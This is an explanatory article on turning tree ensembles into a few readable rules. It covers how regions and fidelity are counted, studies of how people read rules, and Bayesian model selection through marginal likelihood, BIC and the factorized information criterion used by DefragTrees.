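# Simplifying tree ensembles into a few readable rules, with Bayesian model selection to choose how many

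## Why is a tree ensemble hard to read, and what must a simpler version keep?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, often several hundred. The two common kinds, random forests and boosted trees, are among the most accurate predictors on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a measurement. They are also nearly unreadable, because a person can follow one small tree but can't trace hundreds and combine their results mentally.

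Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to replace trained ensembles with something short that behaves in nearly the same way, such as a few if-then rules or one small tree. It is hard to decide how short the replacement should be, because it must be simple enough to read but still keep the patterns that made the ensemble worth training. DefragTrees, the method Hara and Hayashi (2017) introduced in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, decides this with Bayesian model selection, a statistical way of weighing how well a model fits against how complicated it is. To judge DefragTrees or any rival method, we need to know what makes an ensemble hard to read and how to measure how much of the ensemble the short version keeps.

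### One tree, read as a list of boxes

A decision tree passes an input through a series of tests. The input is a row of numbers, one per feature, such as a person's age (x₁) and income (x₂). Each internal node has a split, which is a test of the form "feature d is greater than threshold b", and the result determines which of two branches the input takes. The path ends at a leaf, which has a fixed output (a class in classification, a number in regression). The depth of a leaf is the number of splits on the path to it, and the depth of a tree is the depth of its deepest leaf.

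Joining the tests along one path with "and" gives a rule. In Hara and Hayashi's example, a leaf sits behind four tests: x₁ > b₁, x₂ ≤ b₂, x₃ > b₃ and x₃ ≤ b₃′. When all four hold, the tree outputs that leaf's value. The tests limit x₁ to values above b₁, x₂ to values up to b₂, and x₃ to the interval between b₃ and b₃′, so the leaf occupies a box in the input space, unbounded on some sides, called its region. A tree with 12 leaves divides the input space into 12 boxes that don't overlap, each with an output, because every input reaches exactly one leaf.

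Even a single tree becomes unreadable if it grows deep enough, because it has one rule per leaf and the number of leaves can double with each extra level. A tree of height h has at most 2^h rules (*Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, 2024), which allows up to 8 rules at height 3, 64 at height 6 and 1,024 at height 10.

Small trees are easy to read but often predict poorly. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) used a survey of 4,000 American households to fit a four-leaf tree that can be fully explained in four sentences. It predicts income from the spouse's years of education and the respondent's self-reported social class. On new data, the tree explained 28% of the variation in income (R² = 0.28), while an ensemble of 500 boosted trees explained 55%.

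### Adding up many trees

A random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, trains each tree separately on a random resample of the data and lets each split choose from only a random subset of the features, so that the trees make different mistakes. Boosting trains the trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Breiman graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

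For someone trying to read the finished model, the training hardly matters. What matters is how the outputs combine. In regression the ensemble computes a weighted sum of its T trees,

y = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_T f_T(x),

where f_t(x) is the output of tree t and w_t its weight. In classification it takes a weighted vote, and the class with the most total weight behind it wins. (Boosted classifiers usually add up numeric scores and turn the total into a class at the end. The counting below is the same.)

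Each input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the ensemble's output depends only on which leaves those are. The inputs that land in the same leaves occupy the overlap of T boxes, and an overlap of boxes is itself a box. The ensemble is therefore a list of boxes with an output on each, like a single tree. It has one box for every combination of leaves, one per tree, that all overlap. These boxes are the ensemble's regions, and G is their number.

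Three tiny trees show how this works. Tree A has the single split x₁ > 0.3, tree B has x₁ > 0.5, and tree C has x₂ > 0.5. Each outputs 1 if its test holds and 0 if it fails, and all three have equal weight. Two leaves per tree make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. But no number is both at most 0.3 and above 0.5, so the two combinations that need this (one for each leaf of tree C) are empty. Six regions remain:

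| x₁ | x₂ | Outputs of A, B, C | Majority vote | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 | up to 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| up to 0.3 | above 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | up to 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| above 0.5 | up to 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the trees vote, the six boxes can be merged into four without changing any prediction, because every point with x₁ up to 0.3 gets a 0 whatever x₂ is, and every point with x₁ above 0.5 gets a 1. If the trees average, the two boxes with output 1/3 touch only at a corner, as do the two with output 2/3, so any shorter list of boxes gets some outputs wrong. In a real ensemble, a simplification method can merge some boxes without changing any prediction but has to approximate the rest.

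### How many regions?

Counting the regions of a real forest is laborious, but two ceilings are easy to compute. One is the product of the leaf counts, L₁ × L₂ × … × L_T, since a region is a choice of one leaf per tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, use this bound. The other comes from forgetting the trees and looking only at their thresholds. If feature j appears in the ensemble with m_j distinct thresholds, those thresholds cut its axis into m_j + 1 intervals, and all the features together make a grid of

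(m₁ + 1) × (m₂ + 1) × … × (m_p + 1)

cells. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, build on this grid, because the output of the ensemble is constant inside each cell. Every region is a block of one or more cells, so there cannot be more regions than cells. In the three-tree example the leaf product gives 8 and the grid gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6, which happens to be exact.

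Which ceiling is lower depends on the shape of the ensemble. Two trees with eight leaves each have at most 64 regions by the leaf product, but if their 14 splits use two thresholds on each of seven features, the grid has 3^7 = 2,187 cells. With many trees, the grid gives the lower ceiling. If 8 features have 20 distinct thresholds each, and every threshold has its own one-split tree, the leaf product is 2^160, a 49-digit number, while the grid has 21^8 cells, about 38 billion. That is still far too many for a reader, and the ensemble actually has that many regions, because with one-split trees every grid cell is a separate region.

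Real forests have far fewer regions than the product of their trees' leaf counts, but still too many to read. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the regions of random forests on several standard datasets by adding one tree at a time and keeping every overlap between an existing box and a leaf of the new tree. Adding a tree never lowers the count, because its leaves cover the whole space and so at least one piece of each existing box remains. The count grew exponentially and passed a million within a handful of trees. Their trees were fully grown and deep, averaging 49 levels on one dataset. Hara and Hayashi give a milder example, a toy problem with two features and a simple underlying pattern, where the first five trees of an ensemble already made around 1,000 regions. By the grid bound, that many rectangles need at least 62 distinct thresholds, or about a dozen per tree, so even trees that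 aren't especially large can produce them.

Liu and colleagues describe their 500 boosted trees of depth 6 as 32,000 rules, which is 500 trees times 64 leaves. These are leaf rules, and each new tree adds only its own leaves to the total, whereas it can multiply the number of regions. The example with 160 one-split trees has just 320 leaf rules but 38 billion regions.

A leaf rule gives only part of a prediction, while a region, written out as a rule, gives the full prediction but only for the inputs inside it. In the household-income ensemble, 500 leaf rules apply to every input at once, with up to 3,000 conditions between them, and each contributes a small part of the prediction. Simplified models differ in the same way. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules that reached an R² of 0.50, close to the ensemble's 0.55. Their prediction is a weighted sum of the rules, so several can apply to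 one household, and ten rules can produce up to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Hara and Hayashi aim for K regions, with K far smaller than G, where a reader finds the one that applies and reads off the output, so ten rules give only ten answers.

### Fewer trees or smaller trees?

A reader may want to understand one prediction rather than the whole list of regions. They often want to know, for example, why an applicant was refused and what would have changed the decision. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, asked how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions exactly, and how the difficulty depends on the number and size of the trees. They studied five explanation tasks, each starting from a model and one input.

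- Check a sufficient reason: if certain features keep their present values, does the output stay the same whatever happens to the others?
- Minimum sufficient reason: find the smallest set of features with that property.
- Minimum change required: find the smallest set of features whose alteration could change the output.
- Count completions: fix some features and work out what share of all settings of the rest leaves the output as it is.
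- Shapley values: give each feature an importance score, by averaging the effect of knowing its value over all subsets of the other features.

The table summarizes their results. "Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model. The other entries are classes whose hardest problems have no polynomial algorithm if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption of complexity theory. NP and coNP are the least hard of these classes, while Σ₂ᵖ and #P (the class for counting problems) are believed to be harder.

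| Task | One tree | Ensemble, any number of trees | Ensemble, fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Minimum change required | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | polynomial |
| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | polynomial |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |

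Bassan and colleagues proved that all five tasks stay intractable even if the size of each tree is capped at a constant, as long as the number of trees can grow. Capping the number of trees makes four of the five solvable in polynomial time. The exception is finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Finding a sufficient set of features from which nothing can be dropped, but which need not be the smallest, is a weaker version of that task and also becomes polynomial when the number of trees is capped.

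The asymmetry comes from the same product of leaf counts as before. The algorithms behind the four polynomial results take time on the order of m^k for k trees with m leaves each. If an ensemble has 300 leaves in total, three trees of 100 leaves give 100^3, or a million, combinations, while a hundred trees of 3 leaves give 3^100, about 5 × 10^47. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter.

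Even where the running time is polynomial, the number of trees is in the exponent, so ten trees with 100 leaves each already mean 10^20 combinations in the worst case, and hardly anybody deploys a forest of only three trees. The theorems also describe worst-case computation, not readability. An algorithm can easily handle a tree with 100 leaves, but a person would find it hard to read. The theorems do imply that we can't expect exact explanations to become easy to compute if we keep all 500 trees and prune each to a handful of leaves. The exception is pruning to one split per tree. With yes-or-no features, such an ensemble is a linear model, which adds up one contribution per feature, and three of the five tasks are polynomial for linear models (the two about sufficient reasons and the one about the minimum change). With larger trees, the difficulty comes from combining them, which a short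 list of regions or a single tree avoids.

### What a short version has to keep

A simpler version of a tree ensemble can keep the ensemble's predictions or its accuracy, and papers on simplification do not always separate the two. Fidelity is how often the simplified model agrees with the ensemble, while accuracy is how often a model agrees with the true outcomes. In regression, where predictions rarely match exactly, both are usually measured by the average squared difference or R², computed against the ensemble's outputs for fidelity and against the true outcomes for accuracy.

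Fidelity, or how often the rules agree with the ensemble, and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. Suppose an ensemble is right on 85% of cases and a rule list agrees with it on 90%. In the worst case, the ensemble is right wherever they disagree, and the rule list is right on only 75%. In the best case, every disagreement is a mistake by the ensemble that the rule list corrects, and the rule list is right on 95%. Accuracy matters more if the rules will replace the ensemble, but explaining the decisions of an ensemble already in use requires fidelity, even to its errors.

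Fidelity can change completely with the inputs used to measure it, even if both models stay the same. For example, the single test "1 if x₁ is above 0.5, otherwise 0" could replace the three voting trees from earlier. It disagrees with them only in the box where x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.5. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, a tenth of them fall in that box and fidelity is 90%. If x₁ and x₂ rise together in the population so that no inputs fall in the box, fidelity is 100%. If almost all inputs fall in the box, fidelity is close to zero.

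In a real forest this gap is large because most regions contain no data. A dataset of N rows can occupy at most N regions, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that ordinary forests reach that limit after a handful of trees, with nearly every occupied region holding a single row. A fidelity score from 1,000 test rows therefore comes from at most 1,000 regions, out of what may be billions. Training rows give a weaker test than rows the ensemble has not seen. A fully grown forest reproduces nearly all its training labels, so agreeing with the forest on those rows is almost the same as agreeing with the labels, and the score hardly tests whether the rules follow the forest elsewhere.

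Vidal and colleagues require the replacement, a single tree, to match the ensemble on every possible input, and they prove that even checking whether a proposed tree does so is NP-hard. Such a strict requirement seems unnecessary as long as the population stays the same, because most regions without data describe combinations that never occur, like a five-year-old with thirty years of work experience. It is more useful if the model will be applied to new kinds of cases, or if an auditor wants to know what the ensemble would predict for an input nobody has tried yet.

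Even on sensible inputs, high fidelity can mean very little. Suppose the ensemble outputs one class 28.5 times as often as the other. A simplified model with no conditions, which always outputs the common class, agrees with the ensemble on 28.5 of every 29.5 cases, or 96.6%. It is as short as a model can be, but it never predicts the rare class, such as fraud or disease, which is presumably what the ensemble was built to detect.

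Macro-F1 makes this problem visible. Precision is the fraction of the cases the model put in a class that belong there, and recall is the fraction of the cases belonging to the class that the model found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For the constant model, the common class has precision 0.966 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.983. The rare class has recall 0 and an F1 of 0, so macro-F1 is about 0.49. Adding one rule that catches half of the rare cases with no false alarms raises plain agreement only from 96.6% to 98.3%, but it raises macro-F1 to 0.83. Macro-F1 can also be computed against the true outcomes, where it likewise shows when a model with high accuracy does poorly on a rare class.

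All this has to be weighed against size, which a simplification is supposed to reduce. The obvious measure of size is the number of rules, K. Others are the total number of conditions, the number of conditions in the longest rule and, for a tree, the depth. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists further measures that researchers use, including the number of distinct features and the amount of overlap between rules. Liu and colleagues treat the number of rules as the number of sentences someone has to read and the depth as the complexity of each sentence.

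These measures can conflict. A 2018 paper on how people judge rules, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, shows two rule lists that identify the poisonous mushrooms in the same well-known dataset. One list is longer, but most of its rules have a single condition, such as a foul odour. The other has only seven rules, but each has two to seven conditions. The seven-rule list is simpler by rule count and the longer list is simpler by rule length, but these counts can't determine which list a person would rather use.

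### What readers can manage

Experiments have partly settled this question. Lage, Chen and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled one, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They wrote rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines by hand about the food preferences and illnesses of invented aliens, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Participants had to work out the recommendation that followed from the rules, check a proposed one, or decide whether changing one observation would change it. They recruited 150 people online for each version of the rule-length experiment and analysed only those who passed the practice questions, 59 for food and 69 for medicine.

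Each additional line added about one second to readers' response time. Each additional term in a line's conclusion added more, between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. A newly defined concept, which readers have to look up and remember, added about six seconds. None of these changes significantly affected the share of correct answers. Lage and colleagues suspect that the difficulty showed up as time because they had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The effect of the number of lines is small, and its significance is a little uncertain because the paper's text places the significant result in the food version, while its regression table has the much smaller p-value in the medicine version. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study with the same kind of rule sets, found the same ordering, with extra lines and new concepts slowing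 people down far more than repeated variables did.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports similar evidence from an online quiz in which 70 undergraduates applied the output of several rule-learning algorithms to given cases. They took less than half as long with the most compact rule sets as with those from two older algorithms. They had more trouble with a model that chains its rules with "else if", probably because they had to keep track of the fact that each rule applies only when no earlier rule does. The algorithms' outputs differed in layout as well as size, so the quiz can't isolate the effect of rule count.

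With trees, the total size seems to matter less than the part of the tree a reader has to use. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, some of them data-mining experts, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches per node and the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf someone must reach to answer the question. Question depth mattered most. It corresponds to the length of the rule that applies to a case, so a method that minimises the number of rules, K, while letting them grow long would be optimising the wrong thing for a reader who looks up one case at a time.

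Unlike these experiments, *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) changed only the form of a decision aid and kept its predictions fixed, as a perfect simplification would. Its 186 participants played soldiers at a checkpoint and used three yes-or-no cues to classify approaching vehicles as hostile or not. Three groups got different aids that gave the same answer for every vehicle. One was a complete tree that always checked all three cues and had eight leaves, another was a table of the same eight cases, and the third was a sparse tree with four leaves and an exit after every cue.

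Users of the sparse tree made errors on 10.1% of trials on average, compared with 12.6% for the complete tree and 13.1% for the table. They also reached the required standard a little faster, after a median of 47 trials, compared with 52.5 and 50.5. The largest difference came in a surprise memory test 12 to 15 minutes later, when 93.5% of them reproduced the model perfectly, compared with 79.0% for the complete tree and 48.4% for the table. The participants were mostly young civilians and the task had only three cues, so the numbers won't transfer to a loan officer using twenty features. But they are good evidence that merging redundant regions helps people even when it changes no predictions.

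Lage and colleagues stopped at ten lines and Piltaver and colleagues at eleven leaves, so their studies don't show whether a list of 40 rules is merely inconvenient or unusable.

Using a rule is also different from believing it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes an online experiment in which people chose the more plausible rule from 158 pairs, each with a short rule and a long one that covered about equally many cases. Across 1,002 judgments, people did not favor the shorter rules on any of the four datasets. On two of them, about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, they significantly preferred the longer rules. Misreading "and" may partly explain this, since the word always narrows a group in a rule but can widen it in everyday speech ("friends and colleagues"). When the experimenters added test questions to screen out people who misread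 it, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

Familiarity with the subject may explain some of the rest. The same paper describes a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which students found larger models easier to understand in a domain they knew (labour contracts) and harder in one they did not (contact lenses). It also cites work from 1993 in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short.

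## How can the marginal likelihood decide how complex a model should be?

Experiments on readers show roughly when a rule list starts to slow people down, but they can't show how many rules the data support. Hara and Hayashi use the marginal likelihood to choose that number. This quantity from Bayesian statistics tends to fall when a model is more flexible than its data require. It applies to any model with adjustable parameters, and the simplest example is a coin.

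### Averaging the fit over the prior

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data for one particular setting of its parameters. The prior is a probability distribution over those settings, chosen before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | w, M) p(w | M) dw,

where M is the model and w its parameters. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe it as the probability of generating the dataset if we sample the parameters at random from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model after seeing the data is proportional to its marginal likelihood times its probability beforehand. If the candidates started out equally plausible, the one with the highest marginal likelihood is now the most probable.

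Suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads, in some particular order. Model A is a fair coin, which has no free parameters and gives every sequence of ten tosses probability (1/2)^10 = 1/1024. Model B is a coin of unknown bias θ, with a uniform prior that treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its marginal likelihood is

∫ θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ dθ = 6! × 4! / 11! = 1/2310.

The marginal likelihood of the fair coin is about 2.3 times that of the flexible model. If nine of the ten tosses are heads, the fair coin's marginal likelihood is still 1/1024, but the flexible model's integral is now 9! × 1! / 11! = 1/110, which is about 9 times higher.

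Each model spreads a total probability of 1 over the 1,024 possible sequences. Model A spreads it evenly. Model B gives 1/11 to each possible number of heads, from 0 to 10, and divides that equally among the sequences with that many heads. There are 210 sequences with six heads, so each gets 1/2310, and only 10 with nine heads, so each gets 1/110. Model B therefore gives more probability than model A to lopsided sequences (two heads or fewer, eight or more), and must give less to balanced ones.

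Choosing by best fit would never favour the fair coin in this example. With six heads, the best single bias is θ = 0.6, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/837, compared with 1/1024 for the fair coin. But model B's average also includes biases like θ = 0.1, which gives the sequence a probability of about one in 1.5 million. Lotfi and colleagues express the loss from this averaging as an Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The factor is roughly the width of the posterior (the distribution of the parameters after seeing the data) divided by the width of the prior, and multiplying it by the best fit gives the marginal likelihood. Here the factor is 837/2310, or 0.36, so ten tosses have narrowed the plausible biases to about a third of their original range.

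The marginal likelihood penalizes a model for the variety of datasets it could have produced, and the number of parameters matters only through its effect on that variety. Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100, both with standard bell-curve priors on the coefficients. If the data lie on such a line, both models can fit them, but coefficients drawn from the prior almost never make the polynomial straight, so the line has a much higher marginal likelihood. They also cite a 1991 calculation by Jefferys and Berger on the irregular orbit of Mercury. General relativity allowed almost no orbit except the observed one, so its marginal likelihood was far higher than those of rival explanations that allowed many.

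### Laplace's approximation and BIC

The coin's integral has an exact answer, but most models' integrals don't. Laplace's method approximates them using only the area around the peak. Take the logarithm of likelihood times prior and find the setting ŵ where it is highest. The slope there is zero, so close to ŵ the curve is nearly a downward parabola, and the exponential of a parabola is a bell curve with a known area. This gives

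ln p(data | M) ≈ ln p(data | ŵ) + ln p(ŵ) + (D/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |A|,

where D is the number of parameters, A is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative logarithm at ŵ, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and |A| is its determinant.

Each data point adds about the same amount of bending, so with N points A is about N × F, where F is the average per point, and ln |A| is D ln N + ln |F|. As N grows, only the fit and the D ln N part keep growing. Dropping everything else leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

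ln p(data | M) ≈ ln p(data | ŵ) − (D/2) ln N.

(Here ŵ is usually the setting with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior.) Every parameter costs half of ln N, whatever it does in the model. For the coin, both approximations are close enough to pick the right model even with ten tosses:

| Heads in 10 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, exact | Laplace | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | 1/2156 | 1/2648 |
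| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 1/109 | 1/82 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | fails | 1/3.2 |

Laplace's method fails in the last row because the best bias is θ = 1, at the edge of the allowed range, where there is no rounded peak to approximate.

Dropping the terms to get BIC amounts to choosing a prior, although none appears in the formula. The terms cancel exactly if the prior is a bell curve centred on ŵ and as wide as the uncertainty left by a single data point. Lotfi and colleagues call BIC a crude approximation because it ignores both the actual prior and how far the data have narrowed it. They say that in practice it tends to select models with too few constraints.

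### Why BIC fails for mixtures

A mixture model assumes that each data point comes from one of K components. Which component it came from is a latent variable, meaning that it isn't observed. For example, a list of people's heights without their sex is roughly a mixture of two bell curves. Component k has a weight β_k, the share of points it produces, and its own parameters ξ_k, such as a mean and a spread. In DefragTrees, the components are the regions of the simplified model, so choosing the number of rules means choosing K.

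Suppose we fit two bell curves to data that really come from one. The fit is perfect if the second curve has weight zero, whatever its mean and spread. It is also perfect if the two curves are identical, whatever their weights. The best settings therefore form intersecting surfaces instead of a single peak. The likelihood is flat along these surfaces, so |A| is zero and −½ ln |A| is infinite. Laplace's method and BIC thus break down when one component is superfluous, which is the situation where we need them.

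Rusakov and Geiger (2012), in *Automated Analytic Asymptotic Evaluation of the Marginal Likelihood for Latent Models*, distinguish two cases. If some parameters are redundant everywhere, BIC can still work as long as D counts only the independent ones. One of their examples, a network with five observed yes-or-no features and three hidden variables, has 41 parameters but only 23 independent ones. Counting all 41 would make the penalty too large by 9 ln N, or about 62 units of log-likelihood with 1,000 data points. Where the surfaces of best settings cross, even the corrected count gives the wrong penalty. The correct penalty there is λ ln N − (m − 1) ln ln N, where λ is at most half the number of independent parameters and m is a whole number of at least 1. Finding λ and m requires algebraic geometry worked out separately for each model, which is impractical for everyday model selection.

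### FIC applies Laplace's method one component at a time

Fujimaki and Morinaga (2012), in *Factorized Asymptotic Bayesian Inference for Mixture Modeling*, got around this by applying Laplace's method to the complete data, meaning the observed points X and their component assignments Z. If we knew the assignments, a mixture would separate into K ordinary models, each fitted to its own points. The likelihood of each model has a single peak as long as the model has some points.

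We don't know the assignments, so the derivation starts with a lower bound. For any probability distribution q over the possible assignments,

ln p(X | K) ≥ E_q[ln p(X, Z | K)] + H(q),

where E_q is the average over assignments drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. The two sides are equal when q is the true posterior distribution of the assignments. The parameters are already averaged out inside p(X, Z | K). The more common variational Bayes method also uses a lower bound, but it puts a distribution on the parameters too and treats them as independent of the assignments, which loses accuracy.

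Now fix one assignment Z and let N_k be the number of points in component k. Laplace's method, applied to each component separately, gives

ln p(X, Z | K) ≈ ln p(X, Z | β̂, ξ̂) − ((K − 1)/2) ln N − Σ_k (D_k/2) ln N_k.

Here β̂ and ξ̂ are the best-fitting weights and component parameters for that assignment, and D_k is the number of parameters in component k. The weights add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are free, and all N points help to estimate them. Only the N_k points assigned to component k help to estimate its parameters, so its penalty contains ln N_k instead of the ln N in BIC.

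Putting this into the lower bound and choosing the q that makes the result largest gives the factorized information criterion, or FIC:

FIC(K) = max over q of { E_q[ln p(X, Z | β̂, ξ̂) − ((K − 1)/2) ln N − Σ_k (D_k/2) ln N_k] + H(q) }.

Under q, a point can belong partly to several components, so a component's effective size, meaning its expected number of points, need not be a whole number. With 1,000 points and two parameters per component, the BIC penalty for each component is ln 1000, about 6.9, regardless of the component's size. The FIC penalty is about 6.9 for a component with nearly all the points and 2.3 for one with ten. The FIC penalties add up to 12.4 for two components of 500 points each, and to 9.2 for components of 990 and 10 points.

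### Why small components vanish

FIC takes too much computation to evaluate directly, because β̂ and ξ̂ differ for each of the K^N possible assignments. Factorized asymptotic Bayesian inference (FAB) instead maximises a lower bound on FIC that needs only one set of parameters. It also replaces each ln N_k with its tangent line at the component's current size. The logarithm never rises above this line, so the replacement can only overstate the penalty, and the result is still a lower bound.

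FAB then alternates between two steps. In one it updates the probability that point n belongs to component k:

q(n in k) ∝ β_k × p_k(x_n | ξ_k) × exp(−D_k / 2N_k),

scaled so that each point's probabilities add up to 1, with N_k taken from the previous round. In the other step it refits each component's weight and parameters to the points now assigned to it. Without the exponential factor, this is expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard algorithm for fitting mixtures. In their work on hidden Markov models, discussed below, Fujimaki and Hayashi (2012), in *Factorized Asymptotic Bayesian Hidden Markov Models*, prove that the bound never falls from one round to the next.

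The exponential factor gets rid of components. For a component with two parameters, it is 0.998 at 500 points, 0.905 at ten, 0.61 at two and 0.14 at half a point. A smaller component loses a larger share of its points each round, which makes it smaller still, and FAB deletes it when its size falls below a small threshold. FAB can therefore start with more components than it is likely to need and finish with fewer in a single run, whereas BIC and variational Bayes normally need a separate fit for every candidate K.

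The effect is clearest when two components are identical. If they split 1,000 points 600 to 400, EM would never change the split, because the data favour neither. FAB moves about 0.2 points to the larger component in the first round and more in each later round, so the smaller one disappears after roughly 800 rounds. Because this is slow, a run that stops as soon as progress looks negligible could end with both components still there.

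A small component stays in the model if it fits its points much better than the other components could. If ten points are a million times more likely under their own component than under the rest, that component keeps almost all of them, despite a weight of 0.01 and a factor of 0.905. A component is at risk of removal if its points would fit almost as well elsewhere, or if it has many parameters and few points. Twenty parameters on five points, for example, give a factor of 0.14.

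Fujimaki and Hayashi tested the approach on hidden Markov models, in which the latent component, called a state, changes over time and depends on the previous state. They simulated sequences from a model with four states and averaged the estimated number over ten runs. For states with bell-curve outputs, FAB found 3.6 states from 250 observations and 4.0 from 500 or more. BIC found 2.0 from 250 observations, 4.0 from 500 and 7.3 from 3,000. Variational Bayes rose from 5.0 to 7.8. BIC's penalty is heavier than FAB's, so it should give fewer states. Fujimaki and Hayashi report that the EM fits used with BIC tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so the experiment compares whole procedures more than penalties.

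The second test was to predict the next letters in six texts. FAB used 9 to 11 states, while an infinite hidden Markov model, which lets the number of states grow with the data, used 11 to 14. FAB ran about three to four times as fast. The infinite model predicted slightly better on three texts and clearly better on a fourth, the Declaration of Independence, where FAB was the worst of the three methods tested. FAB was slightly ahead on the other two.

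### What the theory guarantees

Fujimaki and Morinaga showed that FIC is asymptotically consistent with the log marginal likelihood, but removing components remained partly a heuristic. Kohei Hayashi, who later co-developed DefragTrees, worked on this gap with Maeda and Fujimaki in *Rebuilding Factorized Information Criterion* (2015). The paper generalises FIC to latent variables that can take any real value, replacing ln N_k with a term based on the curvature of the likelihood. For standard mixtures, the generalised FIC reduces to the original formula.

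Let K′ be the number of components that the posterior over assignments actually uses. The main theorem is that ln p(X | K) equals the generalised FIC for K′ components, up to an error that stays bounded as N grows. This holds even when K is larger than K′, where BIC has no justification. A corollary is that every K above K′ has the same log marginal likelihood as K′, up to a bounded difference. Extra components therefore give no gain that grows with the data, and a search can safely discard them. The theorem does not require the true source of the data to be among the candidate models.

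It does depend on five assumptions:

- The data points are independent of each other.
- The prior doesn't become stronger as data accumulate.
- The prior is continuous and positive over the whole parameter space, which must be closed and bounded.
- Any assignment that leaves components unused corresponds to an equivalent assignment in a smaller model.
- When no component is redundant, the complete-data log-likelihood is concave in the parameters (a single hill with no separate peaks) and its curvature is finite.

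The theorem's bounded error becomes negligible next to terms that grow with N, but it need not shrink, and in a small dataset it can be as large as the difference in score between two candidate values of K. The theorem also doesn't show that FIC's penalty is the right one. If every component keeps a fixed share of the data, ln N_k and ln N differ only by a constant, so a penalty that used ln N for every component would satisfy the same theorem for models without redundant components. Hayashi, Maeda and Fujimaki acknowledge this, and keep the more detailed term because it shows which components the data use. The theorem therefore can't confirm the feature that makes FAB delete components, because its effect is within the error the theorem allows.

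FAB is guaranteed to return K′ components if there is enough data, it starts with more than K′ components, and it reaches the globally best solution. But alternating updates generally lead only to a point where neither step can improve the bound.

Hayashi, Maeda and Fujimaki also tested the method on Bayesian principal component analysis, which describes many measurements through a few underlying factors. They simulated data with 30 measurements and 10 factors. Starting from 30 factors, FAB kept about 10 when there were 500 or more data points, but too few when there was less data. EM without a penalty always scored the largest model highest. Adding BIC's penalty to EM's objective worked about as well as FAB with enough data, as the theory predicts, but required a separate run for each number of factors.

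The assumptions can fail in ordinary applications. Hayashi, Konishi and Kawamoto (2016), in *A Tractable Fully Bayesian Method for the Stochastic Block Model*, studied how to divide a network into clusters, using a model with a connection probability for each pair of clusters. In a sparse network, many pairs of clusters have no links, so the best estimate of that probability is zero, at the edge of its range, the same problem as with the coin that lands heads ten times out of ten. They conclude that the original FAB approximation is invalid for sparse networks and replace it with exact integrals where Laplace's method fails.

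### Objections

The best-known objection is that the answer depends on the prior, sometimes a great deal. In the coin example, six heads in ten tosses favored the fair coin over the coin of unknown bias. If we had believed beforehand that the bias was between 0.5 and 0.7, with all values equally likely, the same data would have favored the unknown-bias model, because its marginal likelihood would have been 1/897, compared with 1/1024 for the fair coin.

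Lotfi and colleagues don't regard this dependence on the prior as a defect, because the marginal likelihood is by definition the probability of generating the data from the prior. A different prior is a different hypothesis and should get a different score. Another reply is that every selection method involves some arbitrary choice. *An index of effective number of variables for uncertainty and reliability analysis* (2026) lists the share of data held out in cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest), the strength of the penalty in an information criterion, and the prior in the marginal likelihood. But a held-out share of 10% or 20% is easier to defend than a prior over parameters that nobody has beliefs about.

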